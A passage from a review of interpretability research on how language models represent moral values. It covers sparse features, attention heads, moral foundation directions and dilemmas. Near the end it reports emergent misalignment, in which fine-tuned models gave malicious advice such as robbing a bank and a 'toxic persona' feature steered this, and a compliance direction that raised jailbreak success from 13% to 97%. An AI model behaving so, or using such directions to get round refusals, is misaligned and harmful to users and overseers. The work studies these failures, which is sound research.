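| The component responds to | Moral pairs, with "morally" | Moral pairs, without it | Other norms, with "morally" | Descriptive pairs, with "morally" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral content | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judgement by any norm | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The word "morally" | yes | no | yes | yes |

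The researchers tested seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. These models are small by current standards. Even the instruction-tuned versions received plain text instead of a conversation. The results therefore show how the models complete a sentence, which may differ from how a chatbot answers a moral question.

### What the features follow

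Liga and colleagues used an earlier set of prompts to find candidate features. For each feature, they measured how much its activity at the last token differed between the better and the worse phrase in a pair. They kept features whose difference was larger in moral pairs than in neutral ones, such as a pair about Paris in summer and in winter. This left 37 to 222 features in each of 14 dictionaries.

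However, the moral prompts all ended in "is morally", while most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically". A feature that is active only on the word "morally" stays at zero on both versions of a neutral pair, so it can't change there. Any small change on the moral pairs then makes it look like a moral feature. To check for this, the researchers exchanged the endings in Llama-3.2-1B and measured the average activity of the 91 features they had found in one dictionary:

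| Content | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or a similar word |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Adding "morally" to a neutral sentence raised the features' activation from almost nothing to about two thirds of its level on moral prompts. Removing the word from a moral sentence lowered their activation by 95%.

The new pairs gave the same result in every dictionary. With "morally" present, the features were 70% to 99% as active on descriptive pairs as on moral ones. They were active even on a phrase about a harvest after steady rain that contained "is morally", though the phrase hardly makes sense. Without the word, their activity on moral pairs fell to between 1% and 33% of its level with the word. Moral content makes some difference in most dictionaries, but the word "morally" makes a much larger one.

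Other endings help to show what the features represent. The figures below are medians over the ten dictionaries trained on layer 7 or later:

| Prompt | Activity on moral pairs, relative to "is morally" |
|---|---|
| … is ethically | 0.79 |
| … is socially | 0.50 |
| … is logically | 0.31 |
| Morally speaking, … is | 0.18 |
| … is | 0.16 |

The features seem to respond to a kind of adverb at the position where the researchers measured them. The expectation that a verdict comes next can't be the main explanation for their activity, because the models gave the 28 verdict words a median of 59% of the probability on moral pairs even without "morally", when the features were barely active. The features also don't represent that the topic is moral, because "Morally speaking" at the start of the sentence barely activates them.

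A feature for cruelty might be active at the word "mocking" but inactive by the time the model reaches "morally", so measurements at the last token would miss it. The experiment therefore undermines a common way of finding moral features, but it doesn't show that the dictionaries contain none.

### How much of a difference a dictionary captures

Liga and colleagues also measured how well their dictionaries represent what changes between the two versions of a pair. Let d be the difference between the model's activations for the better and the worse version, and let d̂ be the difference between the dictionary's two reconstructions. The capture is

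$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\|d - \hat{d}\|^2}{\|d\|^2}$$

It is 1 if the reconstructions differ exactly as the activations do. It is 0 if the dictionary reconstructs both versions identically, since d̂ is then zero. A negative value means that the dictionary represents the difference less accurately than if it had reconstructed both versions identically.

This can happen even if both reconstructions are accurate. Suppose that an activation has two entries, one for what the two phrases share and one for how good the act is:

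| | Activation | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Better version | (10, 2) | (9, 1) |
| Worse version | (10, 0) | (11, 1) |
| Difference | (0, 2) | (−2, 0) |

Each reconstruction has a squared error of 2, about 2% of the activation's squared length. But the squared distance between the two differences is 8, and the squared length of d is 4, so the capture is 1 − 8/4 = −1. The reconstructions lose the distinction between good and bad and add a difference that the original activations don't have.

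d − d̂ is the change in the reconstruction error from one version to the other. The capture is negative whenever the error changes more than the activation does, which is a serious risk with short phrases that differ in a word or two. In the dictionaries the researchers examined in detail, the squared length of d was 4% to 11% of the activation's squared length, while the squared reconstruction error was 16% to 29% of it.

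With "morally" in the prompt, average capture was below zero in 13 of the 14 dictionaries, and as low as −1.54 in one. The exception was a dictionary for a late layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, at 0.38. Without the word, average capture ranged from 0.10 to 0.49, so even the best dictionary missed about half of the difference.

These values reflect a limit of the dictionaries, which mostly fail to reproduce moral information that the models' activations contain. With "morally" present, every model preferred the better version in at least 89% of the pairs of each kind. A linear classifier could also identify which of the five standards a pair involved from the activations at the last token, with a median accuracy of about 90%, compared with 20% for guessing. Failing to find a feature for fairness in such a dictionary is therefore very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent fairness.

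It is unclear how far this applies to dictionaries in general. Liga and colleagues trained 13 of the 14 themselves, for six of the models, with at most 28,672 features. The other was a public dictionary for Llama-3.1-8B with 32,768 features, and its capture was also low (−0.09 with the word and 0.10 without). In three pairs, the dictionaries were for the same layer and differed only in L0, the number of features active at once. The dictionary with an L0 of 128 had a capture 0.04 to 0.10 higher than the one with 64 in each pair. More active features improve any reconstruction, but the difference also fits Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's suspicion that most dictionaries have too low an L0.

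Poor reconstruction also affects experiments that remove features. If researchers delete some features and then run the model on what remains of the reconstruction, they also delete everything the dictionary failed to reconstruct. In an early version of the experiment, removing 97 supposedly moral features from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct changed its moral preference by −0.099, but removing 97 random features changed it by −0.092. The researchers therefore switched to subtracting only the chosen features' contribution from the original activation.

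### The same components for every norm

Because the dictionaries capture so little, Liga and colleagues based their main causal claims on attention heads, which are parts of the model itself that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. To measure a head's effect on a pair, they ran the model on the worse version but replaced that head's output with the output it produced on the better version. If this swap makes "mocking a crying child" look more acceptable, the head carries some of the difference between the two versions.

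A simple comparison of these effects is misleading in much the same way as the search for features. In Llama-3.2-1B, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on moral pairs than on neutral ones. But the effects of nearly all heads were larger on the moral prompts, by a factor of 2.25 on average. When the researchers used pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally", the factor was 1.03. So they divided each head's effect by the total for all heads on that pair:

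$$\text{share}_h = \frac{|e_h|}{\sum_{h'} |e_{h'}|}$$

Here e_h is the effect of head h. In each model, they took the ten heads that had looked most specific to morality in the original search and compared those heads' combined share on moral pairs with that on pairs about other norms.

The ratio was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt (97.5% confidence interval 0.92 to 1.07) and 0.90 without it (0.84 to 0.96). So the heads that had looked most moral contributed about equally to a verdict on mocking a child and one on hacking a hedge. They also weren't responding only to the word, because without it they still had four to five times the share of ten random heads.

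The original search might have picked the wrong heads, so the researchers chose ten new ones using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. These heads favoured moral pairs by a factor of 1.04 when "morally" was present. Heads chosen the same way on the other norms favoured those norms by a factor of 1.01, so there was little sign of specifically moral heads.

To test whether the model needs the ten heads, which copying their outputs can't establish, the researchers also replaced the outputs of all ten with their averages over the prompts. With "morally" present, the preference for the better version shrank by a median of 23% on moral pairs and 28% on other norms. Doing the same to ten random heads shrank it by about 1% on average.

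They repeated the removal on 400 short scenarios from ETHICS, a public benchmark, half of them acceptable and half not. Depending on the prompt, the difference in average score between acceptable and unacceptable scenarios shrank by a median of 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for random heads. The scores still separated most acceptable scenarios from unacceptable ones. With one of the three prompts, the chance that an acceptable scenario outscored an unacceptable one fell only from 0.90 to 0.86. Because all the scenarios concern morality, the test confirms that the heads matter for text from another source, but not that other norms use them too.

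The circuit isn't limited to norms. The heads' share was about a fifth larger on the other norms than on the descriptive pairs, but those pairs are all about things. Additional pairs described something good or bad happening to a person, such as winning or losing a raffle. Without the word "morally", the heads' share on these pairs was the same as on the other norms. With the word, it was about halfway between the shares for things and for norms. Evaluation in general therefore seems to describe the heads' role better than judgement of conduct does.

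A clearer exception appeared when the models chose between the two versions labelled "Option A" and "Option B", with no verdict word. On moral pairs, only 6 of the 14 models lost more of their preference when the heads were removed than when any of 20 random sets was removed. Some of what the heads do may be specific to producing words like "good" and "wrong".

A single direction had equally general effects. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the better and worse versions over half of the pairs. They then added this average to the activations for the other half, three quarters of the way through the model. In all 14 models, this raised the scores of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases by 40% to 240% of a typical gap. Directions computed from moral pairs alone and from other normative pairs alone were also very similar, with cosine similarities of 0.72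 to 0.94.

This is good evidence that one broad good–bad dimension underlies many verdicts. That dimension is broader than the perceived harm of dyadic morality, since a badly cut hedge has no obvious victim. The heads provide less support for sparsity in the *few causes* sense. In a model with 512 heads, ten random heads would have about 2% of the total share on average, so ten heads with five times as much still have only about 10%. Even removing the ten heads with the largest shares reduced the moral preference by a median of only 41%.

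### What is specific to morality

The models do represent which standard applies. When given five example sentences and then a phrase ending in "is a matter of", all 14 models gave the words for the standard the annotators chose a higher probability than the words for the other four on 81% to 92% of the prompts. Without the examples, agreement fell to between 54% and 76%. Even with the examples, the words for the standards received only about a tenth of the total probability, so the test measures which standard a model ranks highest, not what it would be most likely to write.

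The information is also present when the prompt doesn't ask for it. For the eight models with up to 3 billion parameters, Liga and colleagues fitted a Jacobian lens, which treats the remaining layers as linear to estimate from an intermediate activation what the model will write. The lens also gives a direction that distinguishes a set of words, such as "morality" and "ethics", from the words for the other standards. On prompts without "morally", removing this direction or swapping it for another standard's direction weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2% to 11% in seven of the eight models. The preference on other norms fell by about half as much or not at all. The direction comes from the vocabulary and not from the pairs, so Liga and colleagues can't have produced this result by choosing a direction that happened to work on their own phrases.

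Dictionary features had effects of a similar size. The researchers counted the features that separate moral pairs from other norms. Because any two groups of phrases differ in something, they also counted the features that separate one pair of norms from another, such as prudence and etiquette from aesthetics and evidence. The moral pairs had more separating features than any of these other combinations in 12 of the 14 dictionaries when the prompt included "morally", but in only 3 when it didn't.

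This looks like a moral distinction that the word "morally" brings out, but the word may just fit the moral pairs better. It goes more naturally with a crying child than with a hedge, and the models' preferences on moral pairs were also stronger when the prompt included it. When the prompt ended in "socially" instead, the etiquette pairs stood out in 5 dictionaries. They stood out in none when the prompt ended in "morally" or "logically", or had no such word.

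The features that separated moral pairs included some for words such as "stealing" and "torture", a few for ideas such as injustice, and many for function words and punctuation. The researchers chose features using half of the pairs and removed them when testing on the other half. When the word "morally" was absent, removing these features reduced the moral preference by 5% to 10% in 4 of the 10 dictionaries tested, and had much less effect on the other norms. These dictionaries therefore contain some moral content that the models use, but not much.

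Even these effects could reflect the subject matter and not the moral standard. To test this, the researchers wrote "twins", pairs that share a scenario but differ in whether it is mainly a matter of morality or prudence, such as driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt and doing so without fastening your own. Three language models checked the twins and were more lenient than the human annotators. Removing neurons that had seemed specific to moral pairs weakened both halves of a twin almost equally, by 5.9% and 5.4% in Llama-3.2-1B, so those neurons seem to respond to danger whether it threatens oneself or someone else.

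The activations as a whole did differ between the twins. A classifier trained on the original pairs gave the moral half the higher moral score in about 90% of cases. The models' answers sometimes differed too. The preference for fastening the seatbelt, or the equivalent choice, was stronger in the moral half in 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, and weaker in none.

So information about the standard is easy to read but has little effect on the verdict. The task may explain much of this, because one version of each pair is plainly better and a model can pick it without working out why. Turiel's questions would be a harder test, because a model has to treat cruelty differently from bad manners to judge whether an act would still be wrong if the rules allowed it. Removing the moral direction might then do far more damage.

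### Is this compatible with steering the moral foundations?

Yu and colleagues steered models with ten features for each moral foundation, which seems hard to explain if the features respond to a word. But they derived those features from scenes that didn't end in "is morally", so the word "morally" can't explain their result.

Steering also doesn't require a feature to be active on moral text, so it can work even if the dictionary captures almost none of the difference between a kind act and a cruel one. Capturing so little is a problem for researchers who want to read a model's moral concepts from active features, but much less of a problem for those who only want directions that change its answers.

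The shared circuit is a more interesting challenge. Yu and colleagues subtracted the average activation for breaches of convention, which should remove much of what all offences share and leave what is specific to a moral foundation. But moral offences are usually worse than bad manners, so the difference probably still contains some of the good–bad dimension.

Yu and colleagues think a single shared negative direction is unlikely, because the wording of the moral and conventional vignettes did not differ consistently on a standard measure of sentiment. But wording is a poor guide to how bad an act is. The loyalty vignettes scored as the most positive, even though they are about disloyalty.

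Liga and colleagues similarly subtracted the average activation for phrases about other norms from the average for moral phrases. Adding the resulting direction to prompts ending in "is a matter of" raised the probability of the moral words in all 14 models, by 6 to 39 percentage points. Adding it to prompts that called for a verdict without "morally" made the models judge phrases of every kind more harshly, but the effect was not consistently larger for moral phrases. A direction can therefore represent something specifically moral and still affect verdicts in general.

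The two sets of results are compatible, but the later one exposes a gap in the earlier. A rise in the care score after steering towards care could mean that the model has become more concerned about suffering or that it has changed how it evaluates things in general. To find out which, one would have to steer with the ten care features and also measure the model's verdicts on manners, risky shortcuts and hedges.

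Researchers disagree more about what separate directions mean. Yu and colleagues take them as support for theories with several moral principles over theories based on harm alone. In the models that Liga and colleagues studied, the five standards were also easy to tell apart, but verdicts under all five depended on largely the same heads. Separate directions for care and authority are therefore not evidence against the model weighing both on a common scale.

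The common scale might not be moral, either. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* interprets the component shared by the foundations' directions as moral, but doesn't compare the foundations with other norms. If directions for etiquette and prudence also shared the component, that would suggest it represents evaluation in general.

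## Do values in conflict or in context decompose into their parts?

Most of the experiments described so far show a model one value at a time. The cases people argue about usually involve several, as when a nurse has to break a rule to relieve a patient's pain. A dictionary describes such a case as a sum of features. If the model represents care and authority the same way in a dilemma as it does separately, one feature for each can be enough. If the conflict changes how they are represented, the dictionary also needs features for combinations of values, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of values.

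### Six directions with a shared part

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* starts with single foundations. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote sentences that each involve one of six foundations (the usual five and liberty). It also wrote a neutral twin for each sentence, matched in length, syntax and topic. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear probe on 32 pairs and took its weights, scaled to length one, as the foundation's direction. The average cosine similarity between the six directions then separates three possibilities:

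| Geometry | Average similarity | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse | near 1 | the model registers that a text is moral, but not which foundation it involves |
| Isolation | near 0 | the foundations are unrelated |
| Integration | in between | the foundations are distinct but have something in common |

The smallest model, OLMo-2 1B, shows integration, with its average of about 0.26. To see what this number means, suppose that each direction uᵢ consists of the same shared part s and a part oᵢ of its own, all of length one and at right angles to one another:

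$$u_i = a\,s + b\,o_i, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1$$

The cosine similarity of any two directions is then a². At a similarity of 0.26, about a quarter of each direction's squared length is shared. The rest is specific to one foundation, or to the particular 32 pairs used to represent it.

The matched non-moral concepts, which included tense, topic and sentiment, also had neutral counterparts. When Reblitz-Richardson instead compared non-moral concepts with a single pool of neutral sentences, the concepts' average similarity rose from 0.013 to 0.53, twice the figure for moral concepts. The choice of comparison text alone can therefore create a large shared part.

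Even with twins, the shared part may be emotional charge. Sentences about betrayal, oppression and cruelty are all upsetting, and their neutral twins are not, so every probe could rely partly on how upsetting a text is. The non-moral concepts can't rule this out because only one of them, sentiment, has much to do with emotion, and it takes at least two to reveal what emotional texts share. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this gap. One could test for emotional charge by using texts about bereavement, illness and storms, each with a calm twin, and checking whether their directions share the same part. The shared part could also still be general evaluation.

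It is also unsurprising that the foundations resemble one another more than tense resembles topic, because they belong to one family of concepts. Six kinds of illness might well share a part too.

The individual similarities suggest that subject matter plays some role. In one middle layer, loyalty and authority are the closest pair, at 0.33, which fits what Yu and colleagues found. Liberty and authority often conflict, but they are almost as close, at 0.32. A likely reason is that sentences about oppression tend to mention officials.

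The directions also depend heavily on the texts used to find them. Reblitz-Richardson computed new directions for the 7-billion-parameter model from five published vignettes per foundation. Each new direction had a similarity of only 0.07 to 0.21 with the old direction for the same foundation. Directions for different foundations, computed by the same method from the original sentences, had an average similarity of 0.41 in a nearby layer. Five vignettes give a very rough average, so some of the disagreement is noise. Still, two "care" directions from different texts can be less similar than a "care" direction and a "loyalty" direction from the same set of sentences.

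### What clustering finds without labels

The probes identified every foundation almost perfectly, yet when Reblitz-Richardson clustered the activations without labels, the groups hardly matched the foundations.

These two results conflict less than they seem to. Each probe only had to distinguish sentences about one foundation from matched neutral sentences, whereas the clusters would have had to separate loyalty from authority. A loyalty probe could have scored perfectly even if it also responded to every sentence about authority.

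Dictionaries can find foundations that clustering misses, even though both learn without labels, because clustering puts each text in one group while a dictionary can use several features for it. Suppose that texts differ in setting (hospital or office), which puts them at +5 or −5 along one direction, and in foundation, which puts them at +1 or −1 along another. With two clusters, grouping by setting leaves a squared error of 1 per text, and grouping by foundation leaves 25, so clustering will group the texts by setting. A dictionary that can keep two features active can record both the setting and the foundation.

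If the dictionary can keep only one feature active, though, it will drop the foundation first, because leaving it out adds so little reconstruction error. The clustering result therefore suggests that the foundations account for little of the variation between moral sentences, but it doesn't show that a dictionary will miss them. That risk is greater if the dictionary is small or has a low L0.

### From two foundations to a dilemma

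To study conflict, Reblitz-Richardson had Claude write 20 dilemmas for each of the 15 pairs of foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony. Each dilemma again had a neutral twin, and a probe for each pair of foundations gave a direction.

If a dilemma were just the sum of its two foundations, its direction would lie in the plane that contains both of theirs. With e₁ and e₂ as two directions of length one at right angles in that plane, the share of the dilemma direction d that lies in it is

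$$S = (d \cdot e_1)^2 + (d \cdot e_2)^2$$

This share is 1 for a pure sum and about 0.001 for a random direction in this model. The average for the 15 pairs was 0.118, which corresponds to an angle of about 70° between the direction and the plane. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson got 0.044 using planes of two foundations that the dilemma doesn't involve, such as loyalty and sanctity for the nurse.

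Both figures come from the best layer for each dilemma, which exaggerates the difference somewhat. Averaged over all layers, they are 0.091 and 0.039. The 7-billion-parameter model and a third OLMo model gave similar results. Dilemmas that share a foundation also had more similar directions than other dilemmas (0.27 against 0.20 in one layer). So a dilemma's direction does reflect its component foundations, but only weakly.

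In the abstract, Reblitz-Richardson attributes most of the remaining 88% to the conflict itself and concludes that the model "represents moral tension". More ordinary differences in style could explain at least some of it, because the single-foundation sentences are plain statements and the dilemmas are miniature stories. When Reblitz-Richardson grouped all 21 directions by similarity, the six foundations separated from the 15 dilemmas. The separation disappeared when the comparison included only the part of each direction within the foundations' own space. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the separation to style, and so explains the same remainder as style in one place and as conflict in another. Neutral twins should cancel some of the difference in style, but the dilemmas' twins were checked less strictly than the original pairs.

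Some of the remainder must also be noise, since each dilemma probe had more than 2,000 weights to fit and only 16 training pairs. The vignettes suggest that this effect could be large. Their two directions for care had a similarity of 0.19, so only about 4% of the squared length of one lies along the other, even though both represent the same value. The vignettes used a different model and method, but compared with that 4%, 12% in a plane does not look strikingly low.

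To isolate conflict, one could write four versions of the nurse's story in the same style. The nurse either relieves the pain or withholds relief, and either keeps to the protocol or breaks it. With h as the average activation for each version, the contrast is

$$c = h_{\text{relieves, breaks}} + h_{\text{withholds, keeps}} - h_{\text{relieves, keeps}} - h_{\text{withholds, breaks}}$$

Care and authority conflict in the two versions with a plus sign and agree in the two with a minus sign. If the activation is the sum of one part for the pain and another for the protocol, these parts cancel and c is zero. A reliably nonzero c would be a representation of the combination, and could not come from a difference between statements and stories.

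### Intention and harm in human judgement

Psychologists have long used this four-way design on people, most often varying intention and outcome. Someone who serves nuts to an allergic guest may or may not mean harm, and the guest may or may not fall ill. If the effects of the two factors add, illness should raise the rating by the same amount whether or not the host meant harm.

Cushman (2008) found in *Crime and punishment* that people judge wrongness mainly by what the agent believed and wanted, but that their judgements of blame and punishment also depend on whether the agent caused harm. According to *Moral judgment as information processing*, belief and desire contribute independently in Cushman's model, which is the additive pattern.

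Later results are mixed. *Temporal Dynamics of the Integration of Intention and Outcome* cites several experiments in which intention and outcome interacted. *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments* asked about punishment and found no such interaction, but it did find one between intention and whether the agent had caused the outcome. *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction* found that outcome had a significant effect on blame when different people judged the lucky and unlucky cases, but not when the same people saw both. The effect on punishment remained even when the same people saw both.

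The rating scale can also produce an interaction. Suppose that people rate blame from 1 to 7 as follows:

| | Guest stays well | Guest falls ill |
|---|---|---|
| No bad intention | 1 | 3 |
| Bad intention | 6 | 7 |

Illness adds 2 in the first row but only 1 in the second. However, the additive prediction for the last cell is 6 + 3 − 1 = 8, which is above the top of the scale, so the underlying judgement could still be an exact sum that the scale cuts off. The same problem can arise when researchers measure a language model's verdicts as probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

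Research on the agent–deed–consequences model found a stronger departure from addition. *Deciphering moral intuition* (Dubljević, Sattler and Racine, 2018) describes moral judgement on this model as a simultaneous evaluation of a person's character, the action and its results. In *Cooperative behavior in the workplace*, good intentions and good consequences improved the rating of a good deed, but neither seemed to affect the rating of a bad one. This resembles the silencing that McDowell describes, although the same pattern would appear if bad deeds were already rated near the bottom of the scale.

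For a dictionary, how the weights change with the question may matter more than how the factors interact. Even if a model had clean features for intention and harm, no single set of weights on them would fit judgments of wrongness, blame and punishment alike.

### Additive models of the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, asked people whom a self-driving car should spare. It collected about forty million choices, enough to compare additive and interactive models properly. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, used the 15 million choices between two groups of pedestrians. Their basic model gives each group a value:

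$$v = \sum_i u_i n_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

Here nᵢ is the number of characters of type i, such as girls, doctors or dogs, and uᵢ is what one of them counts for. Each fₘ is 1 if a principle applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is its weight. One principle counts against a group if saving it means swerving, and the other if it is crossing illegally. The higher a group's value relative to the other's, the more likely people are to save it. The researchers then added more principles and combinations, and compared the results with a neural network that was free to combine the inputs in any way:

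| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Characters only | 71.9% |
| Characters and two principles | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts, such as humans against animals | 76.0% |
| With more contrasts | 76.4% |
| With combinations of two | 76.4% |
| With combinations of three | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The additive model, with 22 adjustable numbers, comes within 1.2 points of a network with more than 3,000. No model can get much above 80%, because people disagree about the same dilemma, and even that ceiling is somewhat too high because it is calculated from the same answers it predicts. The additive model therefore captures most of what can be predicted, and including interactions closes about a quarter of the gap between it and the ceiling.

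The additive model can be much less accurate on particular cases than it is on average. In one dilemma, the car could either hit a person crossing illegally or swerve into an animal crossing legally. The model predicted that about 70% of people would let the person die, but only 30% did. Its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally added up to more than the difference in value between a person and an animal. People seem to put humans first regardless of other considerations.

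Agrawal and colleagues fixed this with a principle that applies whenever the choice is between humans and animals. They say such a principle is at least as complex as a twenty-way interaction when expressed in terms of the original characters, yet a single feature can represent it. The number of possible combinations therefore depends on the features you start with. A dictionary that has a feature for "human against animal" doesn't need thousands of combinations of girls, doctors, dogs and cats.

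Three further experiments confirmed that some interactions are real. When choosing between a human and a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than other humans, so the rule that puts humans first has an exception. People also penalised children less for crossing illegally when they were alone than when an adult was with them. An additive model predicts no such difference, because the same adult added to both groups contributes equally to each and cancels out. The difference appeared in three of the four comparisons where the researchers predicted it, and was absent in seven of the eight where they predicted none. When there was no crossing signal, people gave less benefit of the doubt to those they were less inclined to save.

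These are averages over millions of people, so they may not describe any one person's judgement. If half of the participants always put humans first and half always followed the signal, the average would look like a compromise that nobody makes. The dilemmas also consist of head counts and a few labels, which makes an additive model more likely to fit. Judgements about a promise, a betrayal or a joke at a funeral might not fit such a model as well.

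A small network trained on Moral Machine data can make nearly additive judgements. In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a two-layer network with about 104,000 parameters, which predicted 77% of held-out choices. They worked out a weight for each kind of character from the network's answers. The weighted sum matched the network's choice in 92% of dilemmas, compared with 78% for always guessing the more common answer.

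They then found 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the network from which they could read the sign of this sum with 95% accuracy. Switching off all 45 reduced the agreement only from 92.1% to 90.8%. The network evidently has other ways to reach the same answer, so a judgement can be close to a simple sum without being sparse in the *few causes* sense.

### The same dilemma in different settings

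Context could also change which parts of a model respond to the same moral problem. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, using 54 moral prompts. Thirty-one were versions of the trolley problem that set five lives against one. Fifteen of these varied how the trolley could be diverted, for example with a lever, a software command or a bribe. The other 16 kept the lever and varied who the people were.

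They used Transluce, a platform that describes in words what each neuron responds to. They counted a neuron as ethical if its description contained a term such as "harm" or "justice", after removing misleading matches. Ethical neurons made up about 5% of the list in every group of prompts, but their rank varied when the list was ordered by how active each neuron was relative to its usual range. The first ethical neuron typically came third in the trolley prompts and ninth in the others. In a prompt that asked the model to rank five moral foundations, it came 78th, even though the prompt named all five.

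The high ranks of ethical neurons in the trolley prompts depend heavily on one neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. It was among the top ten in all 31 versions. If it isn't counted as ethical, the highest-ranked ethical neuron drops to sixth or seventh place, and ethical neurons are about twice as common in the top ten as in the whole list, rather than four times as common.

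Other neurons near the top varied with the setting. One described as "Override" appeared for the software command, and one described as "junction" appeared for a laser sensor and a siren. Dasdan and colleagues suggest that a prompt's vocabulary may select a frame within which the model forms its answer. But the same pattern would appear if the model represented each version as a simple sum of the same moral problem and a different setting, because only the neurons for the setting would change. The study found no significant difference in the ranking of ethical neurons between the two sets of trolley prompts, which is compatible with this explanation.

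The model recommended diverting the trolley in 19 of the 31 versions, recommended against it in one, and made no definite recommendation in 11. It would sacrifice one wealthy person to save five homeless people, but not one homeless person to save five wealthy ones. However, the model answered each prompt only once, so chance might explain some of the differences, and the neuron data came from a separate run. Some of the changes, such as bribery, are also morally relevant in themselves. Dasdan and colleagues didn't intervene on any neuron and say that their data can't show whether the setting influences the verdict. One could test this by replacing the activity of the setting neurons in one version with their activity in another and checking whether the recommendation changes.

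### Values on instruction and without it

A model may express benevolence because it fits a user's question or because the developer instructed it to. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) compared the two cases in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*. They collected 26,334 real user questions relevant to Schwartz's ten values and had models answer them with and without an instruction to prioritise a value. For each value and condition, they subtracted the average activation on answers that didn't express the value from the average on answers that did.

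The two directions for the same value overlapped but were far from identical. To see what each contributes, the researchers steered a Qwen model with each direction, and then with what remained of each after they had removed its overlap with the other. The figures are average increases in the target value over five languages:

| Direction | Questionnaire (six-point scale) | Free answers (ten-point scale) |
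|---|---|---|
| Without instruction | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| With instruction | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Without instruction, overlap removed | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| With instruction, overlap removed | +1.62 | +0.52 |

After the overlap is removed, the instructed direction keeps most of its effect on the questionnaire, while the other direction loses most of its effect. In free answers, both lose about half. Removing the overlap also shortens the directions, so some of the loss comes from a weaker push.

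The part that the instructed and uninstructed directions share looks most like the value itself. The ten shared parts formed a rough version of Schwartz's circle, with an R² of about 0.6 to 0.7 against the theoretical positions of his four groups. The differences between the two directions did not form a circle like this.

Those differences were instead much alike for all ten values, with an average cosine similarity of 0.476. If v(s) is the direction for value s, then to a first approximation

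$$v_{\text{instructed}}(s) \approx v_{\text{uninstructed}}(s) + g$$

where g is the same for every value. The common direction accounts for 48% to 68% of the variation in the differences. Here, then, is a change of context that is roughly half additive, since much of what an instruction does to benevolence it also does to power.

Han and colleagues interpret the common direction as compliance with instructions, and it seems to have little to do with values. When they added it to a Llama model that had received harmful requests and an instruction to comply, the attacks' success rate on one benchmark rose from 13% to 97%. Adding it also made models better at following instructions about grammatical gender in translation.

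A "benevolence" direction derived from a model told to be benevolent will therefore also contain a good deal of obedience. Subtracting the average over all ten values, as Abootorabi and colleagues did before looking for the circle, would remove most of it. The obedience is a bigger concern for someone who wants to steer with the direction, because steering would change obedience along with the value.

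The part left after removing the common direction differs from value to value, and the neurons involved give some idea of why. According to automatically generated descriptions, neurons specific to uninstructed achievement responded to personal projects, effort and setbacks, even in text that didn't mention achievement. Neurons specific to instructed values responded more to definitions and standard keywords, such as "warning" and "threat" for security. A dictionary might likewise have one set of features for the situations in which a value matters and another for the words people use to name it. Searching with prompts that name the value would mostly find the second set.

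## Do sparse features detect and steer value-laden behaviour better than the alternatives?

A probe for cruelty needs some labelled texts and very little computing power. A dictionary needs activations from hundreds of millions of tokens, and someone then has to work out what its features mean. The extra work makes sense if a dictionary detects value-laden behaviour better than a probe does, or if it finds something nobody thought to label, which a probe can't do because it is trained on labels.

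### The toxic persona feature

The strongest case for dictionaries concerns emergent misalignment. A model fine-tuned (trained further) on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, may start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, or on wrong advice in a single area such as health or law. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

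To find what had changed inside the model, they used a dictionary of 2.1 million features for its middle layer. They ran GPT-4o on 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen. They then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

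The feature with the strongest effect was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and the researchers named it "toxic persona". Adding its direction made the original model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The rise in its activity perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the fine-tuning topics. The feature also gave an early warning, becoming much more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. The score rose above zero only when the mixture contained at least 25% bad health advice or 75% insecure code.

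*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found similar features in four open models. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62% of answers, and steering the other way returned misaligned models almost to normal.

These results don't quite establish sparsity in the *few causes* sense. Subtracting a chosen multiple of a feature's direction can push a model past neutral, so it isn't the same as switching the feature off. Also, no single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour that fine-tuning caused. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did lead to more factual errors.

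Wang and colleagues had the impression that they made progress faster with a dictionary than with simpler methods, but they did not measure the difference. Ordinary training worked very well as a remedy. After 35 training steps on secure code, the model that had learned to write insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice brought the rate down to 0.5%. The researchers note that this was an easy case, because they already knew what the misbehaviour looked like and the fine-tuning was brief.

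### A value, a character or a style?

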